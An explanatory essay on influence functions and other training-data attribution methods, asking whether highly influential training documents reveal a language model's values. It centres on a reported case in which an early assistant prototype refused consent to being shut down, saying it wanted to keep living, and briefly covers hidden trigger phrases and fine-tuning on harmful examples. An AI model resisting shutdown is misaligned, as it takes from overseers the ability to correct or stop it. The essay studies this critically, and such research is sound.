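# What influential training documents can and cannot show about an AI model's values

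## What influence scores measure and what counts as a value

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for tracing an AI model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Given one response by a language model, such a method scores each training document by how much it contributed to that response, and a researcher can then read the highest-scoring documents. Sometimes these documents share a theme beyond their wording. If an assistant has just objected to a shutdown, and the documents that most influenced the objection are mostly about staying alive, a researcher might conclude that the model has absorbed a wish to survive. That may be right, but it is an interpretation of the influence scores. An influence score has an exact and fairly narrow definition, whereas people mean several different things when they say a model has a value.

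A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate, from a stretch of text, the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on chosen material, such as sample conversations or answers that human raters preferred. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner.

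Both stages work by lowering the loss. A language model's loss on a text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, so improbable text has a high loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient on a different batch of documents and moves all the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

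### The influence score

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Hampel used them in 1974 to estimate how much a single observation affects a fitted model. Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them to language models of 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Their method starts with a query, which is a prompt and a response to it, and looks for the training documents that most increase the logarithm of the response's probability.

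The formula rests on a balancing argument. Suppose training has reached parameters θ at which the average loss over all N documents is as low as it can go. The documents' gradients then cancel. If one document d now counts slightly more, by an extra weight ε, they stop cancelling, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the loss makes up the difference. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes that curvature: how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. To a first approximation the shift is −εH⁻¹∇L(d), where ∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on d. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the response's log-probability gives its effect on the response. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of d on the query is therefore

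$$I(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta)^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_\theta L(d;\, \theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on d would move the parameters. The inverse Hessian rescales that movement. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small move would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents, so the inverse shrinks the movement there and leaves more of it in the flat directions, where it affects those predictions less. The query's gradient is the direction that makes the response more likely. A large positive product means that giving d more weight would raise the probability of this response. Adding one copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N and deleting it to ε = −1/N, so in this approximation the two have equal and opposite effects.

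A toy example shows how much the middle factor can matter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the response becomes more likely at the same rate as either one rises. Training on document A would raise only the first parameter, by one unit, and training on document B would raise only the second, by half a unit. Without the Hessian, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. If the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, including the Hessian lowers A's score to 0.01 and leaves B's at 0.5, so B ranks above A. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight examples of a concept, similarly describes the correction as favouring influence specific to the concept over changes that disturb the model broadly.

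The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the query's gradient combines everything that makes the text likely, including its grammar, subject, tone and any attitude it takes. This matters for values because no factor in the formula separates the attitude from the rest.

### A small change near the finished model

Modern neural networks don't meet the balancing argument's two assumptions, that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reaches it. Many settings fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training before it settles, partly to save money and partly because continuing can make the model worse on new text. The Hessian, H, may then have no inverse or may have negative curvature in some directions. The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. Here G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, is a simplified curvature matrix that never has negative curvature,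 and λ, the damping, is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse.

The repair changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out the new target and named it the proximal Bregman response function. Writing θˢ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, it is the solution of

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^{s}) \;+\; \varepsilon L(d;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^{s} \rVert^{2}$$

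Here D_i measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. The calculation starts from the finished model, gives document d slightly more weight, and lets the parameters adjust, but it penalizes both changes to the model's existing predictions and movement of the parameters. This is very different from retraining without d, which starts from the initial parameters and where every later step can differ.

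Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of retraining small networks from scratch. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The estimates' correlations with the proximal Bregman response function ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are accurate, but for a different question from the one people had assumed. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but anyone using an influence ranking still has to decide whether that question is the one they care about.

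Influence scores may miss how a model acquired its values. Grosse and colleagues expected their scores to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's representations. If a disposition to protect itself formed during such a rearrangement halfway through pretraining, a score computed at the end would identify the documents that could still make the relevant responses slightly more or less likely. Those might not be the documents that triggered the disposition.

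The formula scores documents one at a time. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, as one of the formula's theoretical weaknesses, that even the exact effect of leaving out one document tends to miss the combined effect of several. If thousands of stories teach much the same lesson, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. If a model learned a general value from text, that value presumably came from a great many such documents.

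### How researchers compute it

The full Hessian of a model with billions of parameters would have more entries than any computer could store, and practical methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares the document's gradient with the query's. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which rescales each gradient using statistics from the training algorithm, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, and applies a rough curvature correction. It then gives all gradients the same length so that a few documents with huge gradients do not turn up for every query. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats the layers of the network as independent and approximates each layer's curvature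 with two much smaller matrices.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates the model's output back through every step of the training run instead of using the Hessian. The result is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training procedure (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). Each entry is the rate at which the output would change if one training example were weighted slightly more from the start. MAGIC holds the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed, so its predictions concern the particular model being studied, whereas most earlier methods could at best predict the average over many models trained in the same way. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, MAGIC's predicted losses correlated with the true ones at 0.97.

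That precision is less certain over a long training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and found that tracing through a full run of 30,518 steps produced numerical overflow in 44.7% of the scores. After they suppressed the overflow, the scores still predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance, while windows of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model gave rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Even when rankings were validated, changing the random seed, batch size or optimizer produced an almost unrelated ranking of individual blocks of text (correlations of 0.09 at most), though the broad categories of text with the strongest effects stayed the same. So a claim about a kind of document may be more reliable than a claim about any single document, provided that the kind was chosen beforehand, as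 the arithmetic categories were, and not by looking at which documents ranked highest.

The computation required also limits what influence scores cover. Scoring every document in a pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of theirs. They also counted only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which make up most of the network but leave out the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. And they computed influence on the pretrained model even when a fine-tuned assistant had written the response. This last restriction matters a good deal here because developers use fine-tuning to try to shape an assistant's character.

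These methods estimate a document's effect on the response rather than search for documents that contain it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes tools that search the corpus for exact matches with the model's output from gradient-based attribution, which estimates effects on the output whether or not any words match. The results can differ even for plain facts. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword-ranking method, was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was better at retrieving passages that made the model more likely to produce it. Some of the influential passages never stated the fact and only reinforced a common name or a typical kind of answer. If a document about survival ranks near the top, it is estimated to have raised the probability of the response, but it may have done so through some feature other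 than its message.

### Three senses of having a value

Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of a value, and writing about language models uses the word for at least three things.

An expressed value is a normative consideration visible in a model's responses. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *Values in the Wild*. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than fact, and had a language model name the values Claude expressed. If a user complained of a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". They found 3,307 distinct values. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, and judge it from "observable AI response patterns rather than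 claims about intrinsic model properties". Elsewhere they describe a value as something that guides how a model settles on a response, which is a stronger claim than transcripts can support. Human reviewers agreed 98.8% of the time that the labels fitted the conversations, but this doesn't show that the values guided the responses.

A value representation lies inside the model. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction among them that corresponds to a recognisable idea. They sometimes use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into simpler parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits such as sycophancy or malice. Software can extract a persona vector from a description of the trait in ordinary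 language. Personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these vectors, so representation and behaviour are related. But a model can have a direction for malice and still behave well, because it needs some representation of malice to follow a crime novel.

An internalized value is a value representation that guides the model's own choices across topics, wordings and roles, including when another consideration pulls the other way. This excludes reflexes tied to one subject or phrase, and parts the model plays on request. The definition includes opposing considerations because they help distinguish between possible motives. If a model is honest only when honesty is also the easiest way to please the user, we can't tell from its answers which of the two it was aiming for.

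Cruelty is a good example because knowing about it is easy to distinguish from practising it. A model that can define cruelty, rank acts by how cruel they are and spot it in a novel only represents cruelty. A second model might write a convincingly sadistic prison guard when a user asks for one, then help the same user with a letter of condolence. The cruelty in its writing belongs to the guard. A third model, managing rent collection for a landlord, might have two equally effective ways of dealing with a late payment and pick the one that humiliates the tenant. Suppose it does the same when the instructions are reworded, when the job is a school timetable, when nobody has given it a character to play, and when the humiliating option costs its employer money. This third model chooses cruelly, and the behaviour of the first two gives no reason to expect that they would.

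With the user's request cut off, a page of the guard's dialogue might match a threatening letter to a tenant almost word for word, so anyone who saw only the output could have trouble telling the guard's author from the rent collector. An influence score starts from this kind of text and its probability. It is therefore closest to the expressed sense of value. A claim that the model represents a value also requires examining its activations, and a claim that it has internalized one requires examining its choices in a range of situations.

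### Shard theory's thinner definition

Some writers would say that the definition of an internalized value is too strict, since few people would meet it either. Shard theory offers a less demanding one. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI of a post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, presents their proposal that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by reinforcement events. Its example is a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The person then tends to have similar thoughts in similar situations, without needing to hold any general principle about friendship.

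The theory concerns people, but its definition of a value applies easily to a trained network, and it changes what an argument from training data would have to show. A pull toward self-preservation that appeared only in conversations about shutdown would count as a value under this definition. Much of what Huang and colleagues catalogued is similarly tied to context. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice, and "human agency" when they asked about the ethics of technology. If those considerations steered the responses, each might be a shard. The theory also resembles data attribution because it explains a value by the particular training events that built it up, although the events it describes are rewards, and most of a language model's training consists of predicting text.

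The prison guard is a hard case for shard theory. Nearly everything a language model does consists of producing text, so one could argue that a request for a villain is just another context, and that the guard's cruelty is a shard activated by that context. A shard theorist could answer that the shard is a pull toward writing what the user asked for, and that the model writes cruelty only to meet the request. That answer seems right, but context-dependence does not establish it, since both explanations fit a pattern of cruelty that appears only on request. Establishing it would require evidence of how the model behaves when it can meet the request with less cruelty, for instance when a user asks for a villain and a gentler one would serve the story just as well.

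## The argument from a shared theme to an internal value

Much of the appeal of inferring a model's values from influential documents comes from one exchange with an early prototype of Anthropic's Claude. A user told the assistant that an experiment was over and that the researchers needed to shut it down, but wanted its consent first. The assistant called this unfortunate news, said that it enjoyed living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible, and did not consent. Grosse and colleagues made the exchange the opening example of their influence-function paper and called the query "shutdown".

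Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk on the same work, gave a reason to care about the reply even though nobody on the project thought the prototype could prevent a shutdown. Whatever a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so a stated wish to avoid shutdown could affect the model's actions much later. So it matters whether the reply came from a few stray passages of training text or from something more general.

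### What the search found

The search used four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each model, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least ten million training passages of 512 tokens and estimated how much each passage raised the probability of the refusal.

For the largest model, the top passage came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. A spaceship's crew is about to leave behind HAL, the ship's computer. HAL says it enjoys working with human beings, a crew member suspects it is lonely, and HAL asks why the crew can't stay. In the second passage, a man dying of thirst in a desert is too weak to crawl away from a snake. He decides he has reached his final resting place, then finds a bottle of wiper fluid in his pocket and drinks some. Grosse and colleagues grouped these passages with a comic and miserable monologue about chronic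 illness, in which Body, Brain, Bowels and Depression argue through a bad morning. They described the common theme as a desire to keep staying, living or operating in the face of farewell, death or termination.

The smallest model's list is very different. It includes a history of the Anglican church in America after the Revolution, a report on an Israeli coalition government that "has no right to continue existing", a complaint about stock-market colleges that want to continue existing, and advice on how jobs can continue existing in an age of automation. All of the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query, and in the top 10 the influence was mostly on those words.

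The comparison between the two models is a rough control. The query and formula were the same, and the passages came from the same kind of text, so the formula alone doesn't produce thematic matches. The change from shared phrases to shared subject matter probably reflects a difference between the models. Anthropic generalized this in its summary of the research, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023). If a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training text, the influential passages should include nearly identical thoughts, whereas a thematic relation "would be a sign that the model has acquired higher-level concepts or representations". Grosse described this particular case more loosely in his talk, saying that there seemed to be "some abstract notion of survival instinct".

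Neither statement mentions a value, but a notion of survival is easy to confuse with a wish to survive, especially when the model has just generated text expressing that wish.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

1. The top documents share a theme.
2. They raised the probability of the response.
3. They did so because of the theme.
4. The model therefore represents the theme abstractly.
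5. That representation works as a value of the assistant.

Grosse and colleagues never asserted the last one. They came close to the fourth when they called the shutdown case a striking example of abstract generalisation, because the behaviour seemed to draw on a passage about a human's survival instinct. But they classed the reply as role-play, along with the answers to two other queries about paperclips and superintelligence, and thought imitation was the simplest explanation. Readers who conclude that the assistant wanted to live are adding a step of their own. If any of the premises fails, these documents are poor evidence that the assistant wanted to live, but that doesn't show it had no such wish.

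The claim of a shared theme would be false if the theme fitted only a few selected documents, or if some other description fitted the list better. The chronic-illness monologue is a selected document in a fairly strong sense. It came from a separate search, limited to the 10,000 passages that had the most distinctive words in common with the query. The main search produced a top ten that is much more of a mixture:

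| Rank | Passage | Possible link to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HAL and the departing crew | Talking machine, farewell |
| 2 | The man in the desert | Survival |
| 3 | A circle explains a one-dimensional world to a triangle and a square | Talk of what it takes to exist |
| 4 | An attack on an intelligence report about jihadism | None obvious |
| 5 | Stock replies for a chatbot | Talking machine |
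| 6 | An alien considers whether to let humanity "continue existing" | Survival, nonhuman mind, shared phrase |
| 7 | A household AI refuses to unlock its owner's front door | Talking machine, refusal |
| 8 | A car dealer goes unpaid for a truck | None obvious |
| 9 | A visiting machine intelligence answers comments on a forum | Talking machine |
| 10 | An argument that the law can't force anyone to donate bone marrow | Refusal of consent |

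By this count, two or three passages concern survival, and five concern conversation with a nonhuman mind. Grosse and colleagues mentioned both survival instincts and interactions with AI systems when they described the list. The passages also differ in their attitude toward survival. The chatbot's stock replies include several denials that it feels fear. The man in the desert resolves to face his end, then changes his mind, and the voice of Depression in the illness monologue wonders whether the body could just stop breathing. The paper describes HAL as pleading with the crew to stay, but in the passage HAL only says it is sorry that they can't and asks why. Grosse acknowledged in his talk that HAL isn't trying to prevent a shutdown at this point.

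A filter also shaped the lists. Grosse and colleagues had noticed that a passage often looked irrelevant when nearly all of its influence fell on a handful of tokens, and they marked such passages as spurious. Their measure takes the influence aᵢ of each token in the passage and computes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

If n tokens share the influence equally and the rest have none, the ratio is 1/√n. The cutoff was 2/3, so the filter removed passages in which roughly two tokens had all the influence. This was a sensible way to get readable lists, but Grosse and colleagues did not know whether the removed passages were errors of the algorithm or real patterns of influence. If the largest model still relied on a few exact words for part of its refusal, the filter would have removed some of the evidence.

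A reader can also nearly always find a theme afterwards. The smallest model's list contains passages about a church that outlived its king's authority, a government about to fall, jobs threatened by machines, and NATO after its original mandate expired. The influence fell on phrases they shared with the query, which is a reason to reject a thematic reading, but somebody who had seen only those four passages could easily describe them as being about the survival of institutions. The thematic reading is more plausible for the largest model, because the passages shared few words with the query, but it rests on the judgement of the researchers who picked the example. The crowdworkers they hired to describe influential passages worked on other queries.

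The second premise, that the documents raised the probability of the response, would be false if the influence estimates were wrong for this query. Grosse and colleagues did not test the estimates by retraining their language models without the documents, which would have taken too much compute. They instead compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, the local change that influence functions approximate, for five queries including "shutdown". But they used the 810-million-parameter model, whose influential documents for that query have no interesting theme. Trusting the 52-billion-parameter list means assuming that the approximation also holds for a much larger model.

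Even if the estimates are right, the effects are small. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the response's probability by e, or about 2.7, and an influence of 0.1 means a rise of about 10%. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and that no passage reached 1 for the eight queries they examined most closely, including this one. A refusal of more than fifty words contains far more information than an influence of that size could supply, so the model didn't learn to refuse from the HAL scene, though the scene may well have made the refusal a little more likely.

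### Whether the theme did the work

Even if the documents share a theme and raised the response's probability, the theme may not have contributed to the increase. A passage about a man dying in the desert also has short sentences, a present-tense narrator, a character who talks to himself, and many words about living and dying. Any of these features could shift the model's parameters in a way that favours the refusal, and the score adds their effects together.

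A smaller search by Grosse and colleagues shows how misleading a good thematic fit can be. To compare two ways of calculating influence, they scored 100,000 passages for the same shutdown query on the 810-million-parameter model. Their preferred method ranked highest a motivational talk about the three hundred Spartans who went to hold a pass against the Persians, knowing they would not come back. Grosse and colleagues noted that the talk and the query both contain the phrase "as long as possible". A reader looking for themes could instead have linked the two by contrasting the Spartans' acceptance of death with the machine's refusal of it.

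Scores for individual tokens can help show which part of a passage carried the influence, but the results for the desert story are ambiguous. The simplest way of dividing up the influence highlights words such as "he" and "well". Another method, which estimates the effect of no longer having the model predict a given token, highlights "monster" and "anything to drink". These words relate to the man's predicament, but a model could learn from them how stories of danger and thirst usually go without learning anything about wanting to live. Grosse and colleagues also warn that a token's score draws on information from the whole passage, so the highlighted word may not be the one that mattered.

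Editing the passage would be a more direct test. One could rewrite the desert story so that the man dies contentedly, keep the snake, the heat and the thirst, and compute the influence again. If the score hardly changed, the will to survive did not explain the passage's influence. Grosse and colleagues recommended experiments of this kind and ran them to study word order, but not on the shutdown passages. So for this query, the claim that the theme explains the influence is still a guess, and I think it is the weakest step before the argument mentions values.

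### Abstraction and the famous-quotation check

The fourth premise, that the model represents the theme abstractly, would be false if the model processed these passages using several narrower patterns. It might have one for farewell scenes, another for machines that talk about their feelings and a third for people who withhold consent, and only the reader would group them under "survival". Anthropic's rule doesn't exclude this, because it covers only splicing and higher-level concepts, and these patterns would fall between the two. A translation test offers some support for abstraction, since in the largest model the English passages remained influential when the query was translated into Korean and Turkish.

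The fourth premise is also plausible for a simpler reason. A model that can summarise a story about a castaway must presumably represent survival in some form, whatever the top documents for one refusal are. But nearly every capable language model would then represent survival, including those that agree to a shutdown without objecting. Because so many models would meet the fourth premise, it does less to establish the fifth.

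The case does suggest that the assistant was probably not reciting. A search that finds no copied text might simply be unable to detect it, so Grosse and colleagues tested their method with six queries built from famous passages that the assistant could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. The top results contained the exact passage in every case. At every model size, the top 100 results for such queries were all near-identical passages.

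The rankings showed the copying even where the scores were tiny. The best match for the Gettysburg Address had an influence of 0.452, but the best match for Tolstoy's sentence had only 0.009. This is probably because the model already gave Tolstoy's sentence such a high probability that another copy could add little.

Grosse and colleagues then looked for copying in the assistant's ordinary replies. They used the keyword-filtered search, whose bias toward shared words helps to find copied text, and found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or following the flow of ideas in a whole paragraph. Famous quotations occur many times in a training corpus, so the check is weaker evidence about a source that occurs once, and the researchers acknowledged that there could be subtler kinds of memorisation they couldn't detect. Still, the refusal is unlikely to have a near-verbatim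 source. The model must have put the reply together from more general patterns, but the check doesn't show which ones.

### A fine-tuned assistant and a pretrained model

The fifth premise is about the fine-tuned assistant, but the influence scores were computed for four pretrained models, all smaller than the one the assistant is built on. Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model because the results changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters.

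They limited their explanation to how a response came to be in the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning. The scores leave open why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another, and questions about values are mostly about that choice.

A little algebra shows what is missing. The log-probability of the refusal r under the assistant equals its log-probability under the pretrained model plus whatever fine-tuning added or took away:

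$$\log p_{\text{assistant}}(r) = \log p_{\text{pretrained}}(r) + \Delta(r)$$

Giving a pretraining document more weight can change both terms on the right, but the influence score estimates only the change in the first, and the second could change in the opposite direction. For example, stories about rebellious computers might make a refusal more likely in the pretrained model and also teach it to recognise such refusals as the behaviour of a dangerous machine. Fine-tuning against dangerous behaviour might then suppress the refusal more thoroughly than it would have without those stories. The stories could therefore make the assistant less likely to refuse, even though they made the pretrained model more likely to.

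Extending the calculation to fine-tuning is hard. Many parameter settings fit the small fine-tuning dataset equally well, and which one the model ends up with depends on the details of the optimizer and on everything the model learned beforehand. The influence algorithms of 2023 did not model that dependence. Grosse considered the omission important because, he told his audience, if language models ever start to scheme against people, the cause will probably be an unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective.

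Even a complete calculation would not settle the fifth premise. The premise would be false if the assistant used its representation of survival only to write what a machine in its position usually says in fiction, or if it refused under this wording of the question but agreed under another. One reply to a question about consent, where the assistant lost nothing by refusing, is very weak evidence for the premise. To support it, researchers would have to vary the situation. For instance, they could give the assistant a task that it could finish only by allowing its own replacement, and see whether it gave up the task to stay running.

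### The last premise under shard theory

The fifth premise is much easier to meet under shard theory, because the definition of a value in CHAI's summary includes a pull toward self-preservation that appears only in talk of shutdown. By that definition, someone who has avoided infection tests ever since a positive result forced them to isolate alone has a small value against taking tests.

This standard is so broad that it comes close to making the premise true by definition. The assistant refused, so something in the network, activated by that conversation, must have pushed it toward refusing. The refusal doesn't show whether the push was toward staying in operation or only toward producing a certain kind of sentence. A value this narrow also supports few predictions. It gives no reason to expect that the same assistant, while working on a long programming task, would interfere with a process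 that was about to stop it. People who worry about a survival instinct in AI systems mostly worry about that kind of interference.

The theory's requirement that shards form through reinforcement is harder to meet. According to the LessWrong article *shard theory*, reinforcement in a neural network means that training strengthens the circuits that led to the reinforcement. The documents in the shutdown case are pretraining text, and training on text about HAL did not reward the model for surviving. Every training step does strengthen whatever helped to predict the next token, which one could call a sort of reinforcement. But this reinforces the prediction of HAL's lines, and a computation that predicts them well need not steer toward HAL's goals.

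Fine-tuning from human preferences fits the theory better. If raters had preferred replies in which the assistant spoke warmly of its own existence, training would have strengthened whatever produced those replies, and a shard for self-preservation in conversation might have formed as the theory describes. Evidence for this would be in the rated conversations, which Grosse and colleagues did not score.

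## Whether the top-ranked documents, and their theme, explain the behaviour

Some document will rank highest even if the influence scores are random. If ten million scores were drawn from a bell curve, the highest would be about five standard deviations above the average, and it would look like a discovery to anyone who saw it alone. So the existence of a most influential document is not evidence that it explains the behaviour. To get that evidence, researchers have to compare the top-ranked documents with the rest, both in what they contain and in how the model changes when they are removed from the training data.

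### What a top ten leaves out

Grosse and colleagues looked at the highest influence scores from a scan of five million passages and found that a power law fitted them best for most queries. Under a power law, extreme scores are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For the shutdown query, the tail was so heavy that the fitted distribution had no finite standard deviation. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

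The top 1% of passages supplied far more than 1% of the positive influence, so they clearly matter more than ordinary passages. But between 48% and 88% of that influence came from passages below the top 1%. In a scan of ten million passages, the top 1% is also 100,000 passages, and a reader looks at ten or twenty of them.

The percentages also leave out negative influence. A passage can make a response less likely, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that many scores might be positive or negative at random and largely cancel out. They knew of no good way to correct for this. A list of the top passages doesn't show what the opposing passages were like. If the hundred passages that did most to make the refusal to be shut down less likely were also about staying alive, that theme could not explain why some passages made the refusal more likely and others made it less likely.

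The search also left part of the corpus unscored. If a search covers a random 2% of a corpus, it has a 2% chance of including the single most influential passage. This is a problem for claims about the HAL scene in particular, which ranked first only among the passages searched. It matters less for claims about kinds of passage, because a random sample of ten million passages should contain the common kinds in roughly the right proportions.

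A more serious gap is the lack of a base rate. Two or three of the top ten passages for the shutdown query concern survival. If one ordinary passage in a hundred concerned survival, ten passages picked at random would include two or more such passages only about 0.4% of the time. If one in ten did, it would happen 26% of the time. A reader could quite easily reach a rate of one in ten by counting loosely related passages, such as one about a struggling coalition government, as stories of survival. Grosse and colleagues did not report how often the theme appeared in passages with ordinary scores, so we can't tell from the top ten whether it was unusually common among the influential ones.

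### What the crowdworkers saw

Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through the company Surge AI to review influential passages for seven queries. These included an arithmetic problem about a babysitter's wages, a question about a bullet, a piece of search code, and a query called "trade", in which the assistant turns down a deal that would let it be slightly harmful in return for being very helpful. The workers received the six most influential passages for each query at each of three model sizes, or 126 query-passage pairs in total. They summarised each passage and wrote a sentence on how it related to the query. Overall, they found most of the passages relevant.

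The appendix prints the instructions and all the answers. The workers saw only top-ranked passages, with no random or matched passages for comparison. The instructions told them that the passages came from a chatbot's training data, that experiments suggested the passages influenced how the chatbot processed the query, and that "some connections might be subtle". This invited them to find connections, and some that they found were strained. One worker linked a text about photographers' "shots" to the bullet. Another, asked to explain why JavaScript code ranked high for the babysitting sum, wondered whether the model had connected the dollar signs in the code with the dollars in the sum. A story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell seemed relevant to the trade query because some shadows in it behaved harmfully.

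The trade query is the closest of the seven to a question about values. Grosse and colleagues thought the smallest model's influential passages typically had only superficial overlap with it, such as the phrase "race to the bottom". The workers still offered some link for all six passages. One of them related a reflection on the Book of Revelation to the assistant's reply, saying that both discuss morality. If a reader can find a moral theme in the output of a model that seems to have matched phrases, finding one in a larger model's output is weaker evidence than it appears.

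The workers didn't see a connection in every passage, though. For the babysitting sum, they found no real connection for five of the smallest model's six passages, while four of the largest model's six contained worked mathematical problems. They didn't know which model a passage belonged to, so their expectations can't explain the difference. This is decent evidence that influential passages become more relevant as models grow. But people can agree much more easily on whether a passage contains arithmetic than on whether it expresses a wish to survive.

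A blind comparison could measure the theme properly. Raters would read the top passages shuffled with controls, without knowing which were which or what the researchers hoped to find. Random passages would give the theme's base rate. Controls matched for genre, length and vocabulary would show whether the theme explains anything those features don't, and passages from the bottom of the ranking would show whether the theme is related to the direction of the influence. The researchers would also have to define the theme beforehand, or derive it from one half of the list and test it on the other. A simpler version could reuse the 126 existing pairs by showing workers each query with a passage that had ranked high for a different one, and counting how often they still reported a connection.

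Ten passages would be far too few to test whether the theme is more common in influential passages than in controls. If 30% of the influential passages had the theme and 10% of the controls did, researchers would need about sixty of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

The top-ranked documents also depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from different types of method agreed little, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. A reader might therefore see quite different documents, and name a different theme, depending on which method produced the top ten.

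Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the documents that each method grouped together. Under several methods, including a gradient-based one, safety refusals sometimes appeared alongside statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. The two kinds of text share no topic, but the methods may have grouped them because in both the assistant recites something about itself instead of doing a task. Someone who noticed only the refusals would probably have called the theme harm avoidance.

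### Do high scores predict real effects?

A theme that passed a blind test would still be of little interest if the scores didn't track real influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an early and quite negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they thought they knew which examples should be influential. In one experiment they mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. Fine-tuning on this mixture made both models comply with about 90% of harmful requests, so the harmful examples had surely caused the change.

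Li and colleagues then took harmful responses from the fine-tuned models and checked which training example ranked first for each. With Llama 2, three methods of estimating influence ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3% of the time, slightly less than the 8% expected from picking at random. With Mistral the best figure was 21.2%. A much simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar activations, succeeded at least 96% of the time with both models. When a model explained how to commit insider trading, one influence method ranked an example about recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. The influence methods did well on simple arithmetic problems, but badly at matching sentences to examples with the same emotion and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase when there were several such phrases.

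Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures. One was error in approximating the curvature. They had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and they argued that the Hessian H then has few directions with any curvature. In every other direction the damping term λ takes over, so that

$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

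and the influence score reduces to a plain comparison of gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without the Hessian performed alike. As mathematics it is less than conclusive, since the few curved directions may be the very ones in which the examples' gradients lie, and their illustration used simulated random matrices rather than the Hessian of a real model.

They also blamed uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of the influence methods stayed low and fluctuated between checkpoints, while that of the activation-based method remained stable.

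Their most fundamental reason was that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmful ones (0.13), but the harmless examples hardly affected its safety, while the harmful ones raised its compliance with harmful requests by more than 90 percentage points. This objection doesn't apply to the score, however, because two shifts of the same length can have completely different effects on a response if they point in different directions, and the score is supposed to reflect that difference.

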